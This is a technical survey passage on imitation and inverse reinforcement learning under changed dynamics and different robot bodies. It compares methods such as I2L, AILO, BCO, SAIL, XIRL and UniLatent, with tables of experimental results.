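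In a 6 × 6 grid world, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind, then tested the recovered reward in a south wind and with the meanings of the actions shifted. As the theory predicts, the reward transferred better when stronger winds made the two experts' environments differ more. More demonstrations also brought the recovered reward closer to the true one.

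### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If the choice of environments matters, a learner should choose them deliberately. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner do this over n rounds. In each round, it picks the dynamics in which the expert gives its next m demonstrations. This makes sense when the setup is easy to change but the expert's time is scarce. A robotics lab, for example, can swap one object for a heavier one.

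Their algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable, it picks the dynamics expected to add the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose it has collected 50 units of information about one component of the reward and 2 about another. Dynamics that add 1 unit to the first component have a gain of 1/50, or 0.02. Dynamics that add 0.5 units to the second have a gain of 0.5/2, or 0.25, so the algorithm chooses them.

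Villin and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is then at most proportional to

d⋆ · d_U / (n · m)

in every one of the available dynamics. Here d_U is the number of independent components of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, and d⋆ is a related measure that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. The error falls as 1/n, and the number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. In dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term for components that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

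The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert maximizes this reward plus a randomness bonus of known weight. If the assumed bonus weight is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an added error. The number of demonstrations per round must also stay below a limit, and the warm-up may take at most half of the rounds. The required warm-up length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget in their experiments.

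They tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, and they measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. The ten dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree in one kind of set and unevenly in the other. The environment-design method, from earlier work by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), looks for dynamics where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. The table gives losses multiplied by 100.

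| Method | Demonstrations from | In unseen dynamics | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | Chosen dynamics | Retrained | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | Chosen dynamics | Retrained | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen dynamics | Retrained | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, taking turns | All ten | Retrained | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | Retrained | 18.18 | 24.36 |
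| GAIL | One | Retrained | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| BC | One | Frozen | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | Frozen | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, retraining on an IRL reward for each test did worse than running a frozen BC policy. This contradicts the usual claim that a reward transfers better than a policy, but it fits the theory, since one environment leaves the reward ambiguous and retraining can exploit errors in it. With demonstrations from all ten dynamics, IRL clearly beat BC in the even sets but only barely in the uneven ones. Actively choosing the dynamics made little difference in the even sets but a substantial one in the uneven sets.

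The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 mazes with the same goals but different walls. The active learner without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match taking turns with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the theorem covers, caught up with the version without one after about 60. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative about the reward because an expert that wanders at random in one reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

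### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Often no more demonstrations can be collected, so the learner has to act on an ambiguous reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing approaches by how optimistic they are. Many algorithms take any compatible reward and treat it as the right one. A cautious alternative minimizes the loss under the least favorable compatible reward, but this can be overly conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimize the average loss over compatible rewards.

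A policy's expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid. They derive a formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from recordings alone.

Choosing which rewards to average over is difficult because the set of compatible rewards is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli show that keeping only rewards between −1 and 1 and weighting them equally favors some policies before the expert has demonstrated anything, because some policies are optimal under more of those rewards than others are. They adjust the bounds so that every policy the expert might demonstrate starts with equal weight.

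When the buttons are dead and the simple limits of −1 and 1 apply, every compatible reward has an equally compatible opposite, so the average reward is zero and the agent presses buttons at random. In the new environment with the loss of 4.5, a random agent that starts in room 0 reaches room 1 after two steps on average, and its average loss over both starting rooms is about 0.4. Averaging doesn't reveal which room the expert prefers, but it keeps the agent from committing to the wrong one.

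## Matching states without actions when expert and learner move differently

A learner that can practise under the new dynamics can keep the old demonstrations and try to visit the states the expert visited, without first inferring the expert's reward. For the cart with the strong motor (b = 5), that means ignoring the recorded pushes, which are five times too strong. Imitation from observation, also called state-only imitation, uses demonstrations that contain no actions. Researchers wanted it mainly for videos and motion recordings, which don't include motor commands. *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) argues that under changed dynamics the expert's actions are of little use even when they are available. In its tests, GAIL and AIRL, which used the expert's actions, generally did worse than a state-only method.

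### Matching transitions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to demonstrations without actions. In their method, GAIfO, the discriminator sees a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. GAIfO tries to match the state-transition occupancy measure,

ρ(s,s′) = Σₐ P(s′|s,a) π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

where P gives the dynamics. The objective is otherwise GAIL's without the randomness bonus, and the policy still treats log D as a cost. At b = 5, the policy u = −0.1x reproduces every expert transition, so it is a perfect match for GAIfO. When the dynamics did not change, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL on simulated robots, without seeing the expert's actions.

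GAIfO can fail when none of the learner's actions leads to the expert's next state. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) illustrates this with a grid where the expert moves diagonally from one corner to the opposite one, but the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every square the expert visited but can't reproduce any of the expert's steps. A discriminator with enough capacity learns to output 1 on all of the learner's transitions, so log D is 0 whether the learner heads for the goal or away from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also the same for all of these policies, because it is at its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap.

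Such transitions are common on legged robots. While Hopper is in the air, its center of mass accelerates downward at the rate set by gravity, whatever its joints do. A learner at half gravity therefore cannot exactly reproduce any of the expert's airborne transitions. The damage is usually partial, because a real discriminator is rarely perfect, and a smooth one gives some reward for transitions close to the expert's.

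One remedy is to match single states instead of transitions. A staircase path across the grid visits all of the expert's squares, with one extra square between each pair, so it scores better than a path that wanders off. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), methods for experts with different dynamics typically match state distributions for this reason. But single states leave out the order of events. For example, a runner circling a track clockwise passes through the same positions as one circling it counterclockwise. The simulated robots avoid this ambiguity because their states include velocities, but those velocities also largely determine the next position, so matching states can be almost as demanding for these robots as matching transitions.

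### Imitating the learner's own best runs

Gangwani and Peng's method, indirect imitation learning (I2L), gives the policy a target that is achievable under its own dynamics. It stores the learner's most expert-like runs in a small buffer and trains the policy to imitate those. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the learner's environment and record its states and actions.
2. Train a critic g, a network with a limited slope, to give high values to the expert's states and low values to the states in the buffer.
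3. Score each new run by the average of g over its states. If it scores higher than the worst of the five runs in the buffer, it replaces that run.
4. Train an AIRL discriminator to separate the buffer's state-action pairs from the current policy's.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the discriminator's reward, as in AIRL.

On the grid, a run that stays near the diagonal enters the buffer and becomes the new target. The actions in the buffer are the learner's own, so AIRL can use them even though the expert's actions are missing. But the target improves only when the policy happens to produce a better run.

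The justification is a bound based on the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a function f has Lipschitz constant L, moving probability by a distance d changes the average of f by at most L · d, so

E_expert[f(s,a)] ≥ E_buffer[f(s,a)] − L · W₁(expert, buffer).

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward f that makes the expert's runs as probable as possible, but that requires the left side, which depends on the unknown actions. Replacing it with the right side gives the objective

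maximize E_buffer[log p_f(τ)] − L · W₁(expert, buffer),

where p_f(τ) is the probability of run τ for an agent that follows the reward f. Steps 4 and 5 work on the first term. Steps 2 and 3 reduce the second, because the gap between the critic's average on the expert's states and on the buffer's is an estimate of W₁.

In practice, I2L measures W₁ between states only, which can be smaller than the distance between state-action pairs, so its objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The buffer update also ignores the first term. When Gangwani and Peng measured the gap between the bound's two sides, it generally shrank during training, but they used experts trained separately in the learner's dynamics to supply the missing actions. The bound is better read as motivation for the algorithm than as a guarantee about the final policy.

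### Tests with changed gravity, density and friction

Gangwani and Peng gave each learner the states from one expert run of 1,000 steps. The learner then trained with gravity halved, its body's density doubled or the friction in its joints tripled. The baselines were GAIfO and GAIL-S, a version of GAIL whose discriminator receives single states. Every method trained in the changed environment, so unequal access to it doesn't explain the differences in returns. The table gives mean returns.

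| Robot | Expert | GAIL-S, same dynamics | GAIfO, same dynamics | I2L, same dynamics | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,500 | 5,974 | 5,082 | 5,240 | 1,518 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 6,200 | 3,711 | 3,122 | 4,107 | 2,995 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 3,700 | 2,130 | 2,121 | 2,751 | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 4,800 | 3,217 | 3,452 | 3,320 | 594 | 1,617 |

At half gravity, I2L has a higher return than GAIfO on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, I2L keeps 79% of the return it had under the original dynamics, while GAIfO keeps 30%. On Walker2d, however, GAIfO keeps 96% and I2L keeps 86%, and I2L already had the higher return under the original gravity.

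GAIL-S's return also dropped sharply in some tests. With doubled density, it fell from 5,974 to 923 on HalfCheetah, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. With tripled joint friction, GAIL-S's return fell from 2,130 to 810 on Hopper, and I2L's from 2,751 to 2,084. GAIL-S doesn't compare transitions, so infeasible transitions can't fully explain these failures. A heavier robot with the same motors may be unable to reach some of the expert's combinations of position and velocity.

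Buffer size mattered little. On HalfCheetah at half gravity, a single stored run worked well, and storing 50 did not hurt performance much.

### An advisor for each expert state

The 2022 follow-up replaces the buffer with a second policy, the advisor. For each state in the demonstrations, the advisor recommends the action that brings the learner closest to the expert's next state. If the expert went from (3,3) to (4,4) on the grid, the advisor recommends right or up, because either move leaves the learner one square away from (4,4), while left or down leaves it more than two away.

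Scoring the advisor by the log-probability of its transitions under the expert's distribution would not work, because an infeasible transition has probability zero and the score would be minus infinity. Gangwani and colleagues use a smoother measure called RED. They fix a network f₀ with random weights and train another network, f, to copy its output on the expert's transitions. The advisor's reward is

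r(s,s′) = exp(−λ‖f(s,s′) − f₀(s,s′)‖²),

where λ is a positive constant. Close to the expert's transitions, f copies f₀ well and r is near 1. Farther away, the copy gets worse and r falls, so the advisor can still tell a near miss from a bad one.

Training the advisor directly would require placing the robot in each of the expert's states. The AILO algorithm avoids this by reusing the learner's experience and giving more weight to states that the expert visits more often than the learner. Meanwhile, the learner trains on a GAIL-like objective whose target is the expert's states paired with the advisor's actions.

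The learner still can't match this target exactly on the grid, because it has to spend every other step off the diagonal, where the target has no weight. But it can reproduce the recommended pairs whenever it is on the diagonal, so the discriminator can reward those steps. It also learns to return to the diagonal, which the advisor never does. In all nine tests on three robots, the learner did much better than the advisor acting alone. On Walker with extra friction, for example, the learner earned 78% of the expert's return and the advisor 14%.

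The main tests doubled the robot's mass, doubled the friction in its joints or halved gravity. The demonstrations contained only 50 transitions, or 1,000 for Humanoid. In the table, 1.00 is the expert's return under its own dynamics. VAIL is a form of GAIL that matches states and limits how much information the discriminator can use. The last column shows PPO trained on the true reward in the learner's environment.

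| Robot and change | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Walker, mass | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Walker, friction | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Walker, gravity | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
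| Hopper, mass | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, friction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Hopper, gravity | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Ant, mass | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Ant, friction | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Ant, gravity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Humanoid, mass | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Humanoid, friction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
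| Humanoid, gravity | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Averaged over all fifteen rows, GAIfO scores 0.42, VAIL 0.47, I2L 0.51 and AILO 0.56, compared with 0.78 for training on the true reward. No method is best on every row. On Hopper, AILO does about as well as training on the true reward. On Ant with changed friction or gravity, all four imitators almost completely fail, even though training on the true reward shows that a good policy is possible there.

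The two studies report different results for GAIfO under half gravity. Averaged over the four robots they share, GAIfO earned 32% of the expert's return in the 2020 study and 53% in the 2022 one. I2L earned 54% and 52%, so it outperformed GAIfO only in the 2020 study. The experts and the number of demonstrated states differ, but another likely reason is the gradient penalty in the 2022 version of GAIfO, which makes the discriminator less likely to separate expert from learner data perfectly.

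With doubled mass, I2L keeps a clear lead over GAIfO even in the later study, averaging 0.61 against 0.30 on HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper. This fits the explanation based on infeasible transitions, since a heavier robot with the same motors cannot accelerate as fast as the expert did. On Ant, however, GAIfO beats both I2L and AILO.

### Cloning with inferred actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, bring the same idea to behavioral cloning. Their method, BCO, works as follows:

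1. The learner acts at random in its own environment and records what happens.
2. From these recordings, it trains an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next.
3. It applies the model to the expert's transitions to fill in the missing actions.
4. It clones the resulting state-action pairs.

In an extended version, BCO(α), the learner then runs the cloned policy, improves the inverse model with the new data, and repeats the last two steps.

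At b = 5, BCO learns from random pushes that u = (x′ − x)/5. The expert's move from 1 to 0.5 then implies a push of −0.1, so the clone learns u = −0.1x and avoids the divergence of an ordinary clone on this cart. BCO also needs less interaction than GAIL, which needed at least 40 times as much to reach the performance of basic BCO when the dynamics matched.

BCO is still a form of cloning, so small errors can compound. The inverse model can also be wrong where the expert's behavior differs greatly from random movement. For example, a Hopper that acts at random soon falls over, so its data contain very little hopping. The extended version helps only if the first clone is good enough to reach more useful states.

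Gangwani and Peng found that BCO(α) failed to learn good policies on nearly every task, including those with unchanged dynamics, so its low returns after a change are weak evidence about its robustness. In the 2022 tests, BCO averaged 0.14, but it scored 0.73 on Ant with doubled mass, higher than all the adversarial methods. Gangwani and colleagues say it did poorly partly because it does not account for the change in dynamics. BCO trains its inverse model in the learner's own environment, so that criticism applies only to transitions the learner cannot make.

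The inverse model outputs an action even for an infeasible transition, where no correct action exists. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) introduces FABCO, which detects such transitions by adding a forward model. The forward model predicts the result of the inferred action, and FABCO compares that prediction with the state in the demonstration. For a cart at x = 1 whose motor cannot push harder than 0.1, the forward model would predict 0.9 where the expert reached 0.5, which marks the transition as infeasible. FABCO drops these steps from the training data, and drops a whole demonstration if it contains a long run of them.

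In a peg-insertion task on a real robot, plain BCO failed in all 150 trials, while FABCO succeeded in 66% to 90%, depending on the version. But with FABCO, the human demonstrators also received warnings, on a screen or through vibrations, when their motions were infeasible. They had recorded BCO's data first, so they had more practice by the time they recorded FABCO's. FABCO's higher success rate therefore reflects better demonstrations as well as better use of them.

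### Choosing what to imitate

Adversarial methods can filter infeasible transitions too. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, modify GAIfO so that its discriminator gives less weight to expert transitions unlike anything the robot has experienced. A second network learns to reconstruct the robot's own transitions. If it reconstructs an expert transition with error e, the weight of that transition is

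w = (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where the thresholds τ_high and τ_low change during training to admit more demonstrations.

In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal, and half of the demonstrations exceeded its speed limit. Breaking the limit ended the episode, so a policy that copied the fast demonstrations failed. The weighted method succeeded 90% of the time and GAIfO 15%. When only two of five demonstrated paths were feasible, the weighted method succeeded 100% of the time and GAIfO 50%. In another test, a four-legged robot learned in simulation to fetch an object by imitating human demonstrations, some of which were deliberately too fast or too steeply tilted. With targets in random places, it succeeded 86% of the time with the weights and 35% without them.

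Early in training, this method cannot distinguish a transition that the robot can't make from one that it hasn't tried yet. After 100 rounds in the speed test, the average weight was 0.14 for feasible demonstrations and 0.02 for infeasible ones. By round 3,000, the averages were 0.92 and 0.14. The method also needs some feasible demonstrations. On the diagonal grid, all of the expert's transitions are infeasible, so choosing among them would not help, whereas the advisor could still recommend a step in the right direction.

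A learner can also aim for a later expert state when it can't reach the next one. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that detects infeasible transitions and searches for a path of several steps back to the demonstration. The agent learned up to 64% faster than the baselines when its actions differed from the expert's, but unlike GAIfO, I2L and AILO, it also received the true reward.

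Another recent approach compares states in a learned representation intended to reflect how the environment moves from one state to another. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that this did better than several earlier methods in a test limited to one robot, HalfCheetah, and one change, an expert torso half as long as the learner's.

Sometimes the learner cannot reach the expert's states. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that crosses intersections safely at high speed in light traffic. In dense traffic, no policy can be both fast and safe, so a learner that tries to match the expert's states may drive dangerously. Xue and colleagues restrict imitation to states that some policy can reach under every set of dynamics in question. They also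 train the policy on a known reward, which can guide the car in dense traffic, where the demonstrations from light traffic no longer apply.

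## Learning from a demonstrator with a different body

In the tests with altered gravity or mass, the expert and the learner had the same joints, sensors and motors. A robot that learns from a person or another make of robot faces a larger change. Some of the expert's actions may have no counterpart. For example, a two-fingered gripper has no third finger to curl. The states may not correspond either, since the angles of a human elbow and wrist don't determine every joint angle of a seven-joint robot arm. The best way to do the task may also differ. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand would probably scoop them up together, while a gripper might have to carry them one at a time.

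Imitating a demonstrator with a different body raises what researchers call the correspondence problem. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) describes it as producing behavior similar "in some aspect" to that of an agent with a different body. The difficulty is choosing which aspect to copy. In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) ask whether a humanoid imitating a cheetah should crawl, which copies the gait, or walk in the same direction. The demonstrations are compatible with both. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) traces the phrase "nine billion correspondence problems" to Chrystopher Nehaniv, who used it for the many adjustments a learner might have to make.

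Letting the learner work out the correspondence by itself is risky because it can find a false match. Suppose the expert's cart visits positions 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the learner is a machine whose only sensor reports a number y, which should end up at zero. If training can use any function to translate y into a cart position, it can arrive at 1/y. A policy that moves y through 1, 2 and 4 then looks like a perfect imitation, although y is moving away from zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues require the translation to be the same at every time step, which prevents some false matches but not this one.

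### Altered ants and swimmers

The problem is easier when both bodies have the same state variables. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, assume this for most of their tests. Their method, SAIL, matches single states, as Gangwani and Peng's I2L does, but it also learns which state should come next:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network with random noise in its internal code, to predict the expert's next state from the current one. The noise makes its predictions similar for neighboring states, so a robot that has drifted slightly still gets a target on the demonstrated path.
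2. Let the learner move at random and train an inverse model on the results, as BCO does.
3. Combine the two networks into a prior, a distribution centered on the action that should reach the predicted state, and train the initial policy to match it.
4. Improve the policy by practice, with a penalty for departing from the prior.

The reward in step 4 is (φ(s′) − E_expert[φ])/T, where T is the length of the run and φ is a critic like I2L's. The total reward over a run is therefore the negative of the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's.

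The prior supplies information that a state-only reward cannot. Suppose an expert keeps alternating between two rooms and could have stayed in either. If one room has a higher reward, staying there is better than alternating. If the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good. No state-only reward, including AIRL's, can therefore make alternating the single best policy. Liu and colleagues compare this to the cyclic motion of walking, although the problem is less severe for the simulated robots because their states include velocities.

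Liu and colleagues changed the density or proportions of two robots, a four-legged ant and a chain-like swimmer. Their disabled ant's front legs are three quarters of their normal length, a milder change than in the AIRL test. The table gives mean returns, and the rows for normal bodies come from separate tests with 50 demonstrations.

| Learner's body | BC | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
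| Swimmer, normal | 331 | 247 | 340 | 336 |
| Swimmer, altered lengths | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Swimmer, 1/20 density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
| Swimmer, 2.5 × density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Ant, normal | 5,853 | 284 | −394 | 5,989 |
| Ant, shorter front legs | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Ant, 2 × density and motor gearing | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, 1/10 density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |

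BC scores at least as high as GAIL on every altered body, but the ant results are weak evidence of how well GAIL tolerates a new body, because GAIL and AIRL had already failed on the normal ant. Liu and colleagues allowed less than a million steps of practice there, compared with ten million in the gravity and mass tests. The swimmer results are more informative. GAIL scores about the same on the heavy swimmer as on the normal one, while BC loses nearly a quarter of its return. This comparison is still uncertain, because GAIL's return on the normal swimmer ranged from 56 to 305 depending on the number of demonstrations. AIRL beats BC on two of the three altered swimmers, and on the third, several of its runs crashed the simulator. AIRL learned these policies and their rewards together on the altered body, so these results don't test whether an already learned reward transfers to a new body.

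SAIL has the most consistent returns, although BC beats it on the light ant and AIRL beats it on the heavy swimmer. Its performance is sensitive to β, a setting that controls how much the autoencoder smooths its predictions. On the heavy ant, SAIL's final return was 5,208 at β = 0.1 but 282 at β = 0.2. Replacing the autoencoder with an ordinary network gave a return of −62.

In a harder test, an ant learned to cross a maze from demonstrations by a sliding point. The two have completely different actions, and the only states they share are their horizontal coordinates. Liu and colleagues solved the correspondence problem by hand by specifying which coordinates to match, so the ant only had to learn how to move its legs. It reached the other side 80% of the time.

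### A reward from videos of several bodies

A reward that describes only the task would avoid the correspondence problem, because each agent could learn its own way to earn it. XIRL is designed to learn such a reward from videos of different agents doing the same task. It assumes that all successful runs pass through comparable stages, even if some agents take much longer. An encoder φ maps each video frame to an embedding, a short list of numbers, and is trained with temporal cycle consistency so that frames at the same stage have similar embeddings.

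Take frame t of one video, with embedding vₜ, and a second video with embeddings w₀, w₁ and so on. The algorithm looks for the matching frame in the second video, then looks for the way back:

1. Average the second video's embeddings with weights proportional to exp(−|vₜ − wₖ|²). The result, ṽ, is close to the embeddings most like vₜ.
2. Give each frame k of the first video a weight βₖ proportional to exp(−|ṽ − vₖ|²).
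3. Compute the average frame number μ = Σ βₖ · k, and adjust the encoder to reduce (μ − t)².

Suppose the first video has frames 0, 1 and 2, and the encoder gives every image the same embedding. The return trip always ends at μ = 1, so the loss is 1 for the first and last frames. To reduce it, the encoder has to encode progress through the task. But the loss measures only the round trip, so an encoder that paired the start of one video with the end of another could also have a low loss. This is unlikely in practice because a single encoder processes all the videos, and a finished task looks similar whoever did it.

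After training, XIRL averages the embeddings of the videos' last frames to get a goal g. The reward is

r(s) = −|φ(s) − g|²/κ,

where κ is the average distance between g and the embedding of a demonstration's first frame. A new agent then practises with this reward. Unlike AIRL, XIRL finishes learning its reward before any agent practises.

Zakka and colleagues tested their method on X-MAGICAL, a task built on the MAGICAL benchmark in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The four agents are a short stick, a medium stick, a long stick and a gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once and needs 48 steps on average, while the gripper needs 111. For each agent, they trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, then let the held-out agent practise for 75,000 to 500,000 steps.

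In XIRL's learning curves, agents on all four held-out bodies learned significantly better with its reward than with three alternatives. These were a classifier that recognizes finished tasks; TCN, which learns from the order of frames within each video; and LIFS, which matches frames across bodies by elapsed time. Matching by time is a poor fit when one body takes more than twice as long as another. XIRL's reward also worked at least as well as the true reward, but the true reward increases only when a block reaches the zone, so it gives an agent that is still exploring very little guidance.

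Zakka and colleagues ran neither BC nor GAIL, so these results don't compare reward learning with cloning. They could have run BC for some pairs, because the three sticks have the same state variables and two actions. A policy cloned from the medium stick could have controlled the long one without any translation of states or actions.

They also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated Sawyer robot arm. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the task's own sparse reward or with RLV, an earlier method that needs people to label matching frames. The RLV learning curve came from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In a third dataset, people moved pens from one cup to another with nine kinds of "hand", from bare fingers (11 seconds on average) to clamps (38 seconds). An attempt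 that left the pens in the first cup ended with about half the reward of a completed one, which is encouraging, but no robot learned from this reward.

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) reports success rates similar to XIRL's on the same task, again well above TCN and LIFS. But XIRL depends on good demonstrations. If some videos end in failure, the average of their last frames is no longer a reliable goal. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) found in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* that XIRL struggled with such data. Human judgments of which runs were better often helped, but the resulting rewards still did worse than those learned from good demonstrations alone.

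XIRL also needs several demonstrator bodies. Franzmeyer and colleagues used only one at a time, training the gripper on the long stick's demonstrations and vice versa. Their adversarial method matches state transitions, as GAIfO does, but only in the variables that best distinguish real expert transitions from randomly paired states. These were mostly the positions of the blocks, not of the agent. They report that their method clearly outperformed a version of XIRL restricted to one demonstrator, though XIRL's design suits that condition least.

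### Demonstrators more limited than the robot

Sometimes the learner has a more capable body than the expert. If the expert's cart cannot push harder than 0.1, it takes eight steps to go from 1 to 0.2. A learner with a stronger motor could reach 0.2 much sooner, but an exact clone would copy the weak pushes, and a learner that matched the expert's states would take the same small steps.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* addresses this with LfCD-GRIP, which extends the goal-proximity reward that Lee and colleagues used for new starting positions. LfCD-GRIP still pushes predictions toward zero for the learner's states, but exempts those that fall between two states it can score with confidence. It runs the proximity network several times with random parts switched off and treats a state as reliable if the predictions agree. If a run goes from a reliable state 20 steps from the goal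 to another 10 steps away in only four steps, the states in between get targets of 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps.

In a grid test, the expert could move only horizontally or vertically and needed 32 steps, while the learner could also move diagonally. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. BC, GAIL, GAIfO and the original proximity method all averaged more than 32. But LfCD-GRIP's average rose to 33.5 when the proximity network trained on the demonstrations for ten rounds before practice instead of two.

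In a continuous maze, the expert could use only a tenth of the learner's acceleration and took 264 steps on average. LfCD-GRIP took about 100 steps and the original proximity method took 113, so most of the improvement came from rewarding progress and only a little from the interpolation. LfCD-GRIP always reached the goal, compared with 69% of the time for GAIL, 51% for GAIfO and 12% for BC. BC did not copy the expert accurately, since 69% of its actions exceeded the expert's limit. An exact copy would have reached the goal well within the 400-step limit, so BC's success rate doesn't measure the effect of copying a weak expert.

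The best evidence that copying demonstrations limits performance comes from a real WidowX arm. People demonstrated picking up a cube in simulation, using a controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. On the real arm, BC also moved along one axis at a time and took 100 seconds, while LfCD-GRIP moved along several axes together and took 12 seconds. This compares BC with a learned reward, but LfCD-GRIP had also practised in simulation with the full range of motion, and BC had not. Practice alone was not enough, since GAIL, GAIfO and the original proximity method also practised in simulation and failed to learn the task.

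### Cloning with matched views

A robot can sometimes reuse a clone from another body without practice if the policy outputs commands that both bodies can carry out. On the cart, a clone could output the next position, 0.5x, and each cart's controller would work out the push needed to get there. *UniLatent* (2026) does this for robot arms. The policy outputs a position and orientation for the hand, plus a command to open or close the gripper, and each arm computes its own joint movements.

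The arms still look different on camera, which can confuse a policy that learned from images of only one of them. UniLatent deals with this before training the policy:

1. Choose a hand pose, calculate the joint angles that put each robot's fingertips there, and render both robots in the same scene from the same camera. Repeat about 100,000 times.
2. Make two copies of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. Freeze the copy for the target robot, and train the source robot's copy to minimize |E_S(o_S) − E_T(o_T)|², where o_S and o_T are the paired images and E_S and E_T the two encoders.
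3. Clone the source robot's demonstrations, using E_S to encode the images.
4. Run the policy on the target robot, using E_T.

In simulation, policies learned each task from 300 demonstrations on a Franka arm, then controlled an xArm and a Sawyer without further training. The table gives the percentage success rates for the xArm and then the Sawyer, each from 100 runs. The same kinds of policy succeeded 80% to 97% of the time on the Franka.

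| Policy | Close a box lid | Put a cup in a bowl | Push a ball into a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 2 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| DINOv2 without alignment | 40 / 16 | 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 |
| Images redrawn with the target robot | 93 / 54 | 15 / 5 | 60 / 40 |
| UniLatent | 93 / 81 | 65 / 51 | 89 / 77 |

The ordinary clone failed almost completely, although all three arms have seven joints and accept the same hand commands. Since aligning the images fixed most of the problem, most of the failure came from perception rather than physics. The image-redrawing method used the same aligned encoder, but errors around the wrist and gripper lowered its success, most of all on the cup task. Averaged over the six tests, it succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 76.0% for UniLatent. In the simulated tests, the learner had generous access to about 10,000 additional image pairs showing the objects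 and hand poses of the tested tasks.

The real-world test used only the general image pairs, with an xArm as the source and a Franka as the target. After fine-tuning on ten Franka demonstrations per task, UniLatent succeeded in 27 of 30 runs. A clone pretrained on redrawn images succeeded in 23, and one trained only on the Franka demonstrations succeeded in 11. Every method in these tests is a form of cloning, so the results show how well cloning can work with the right inputs and outputs, but not whether a learned reward would have done better.

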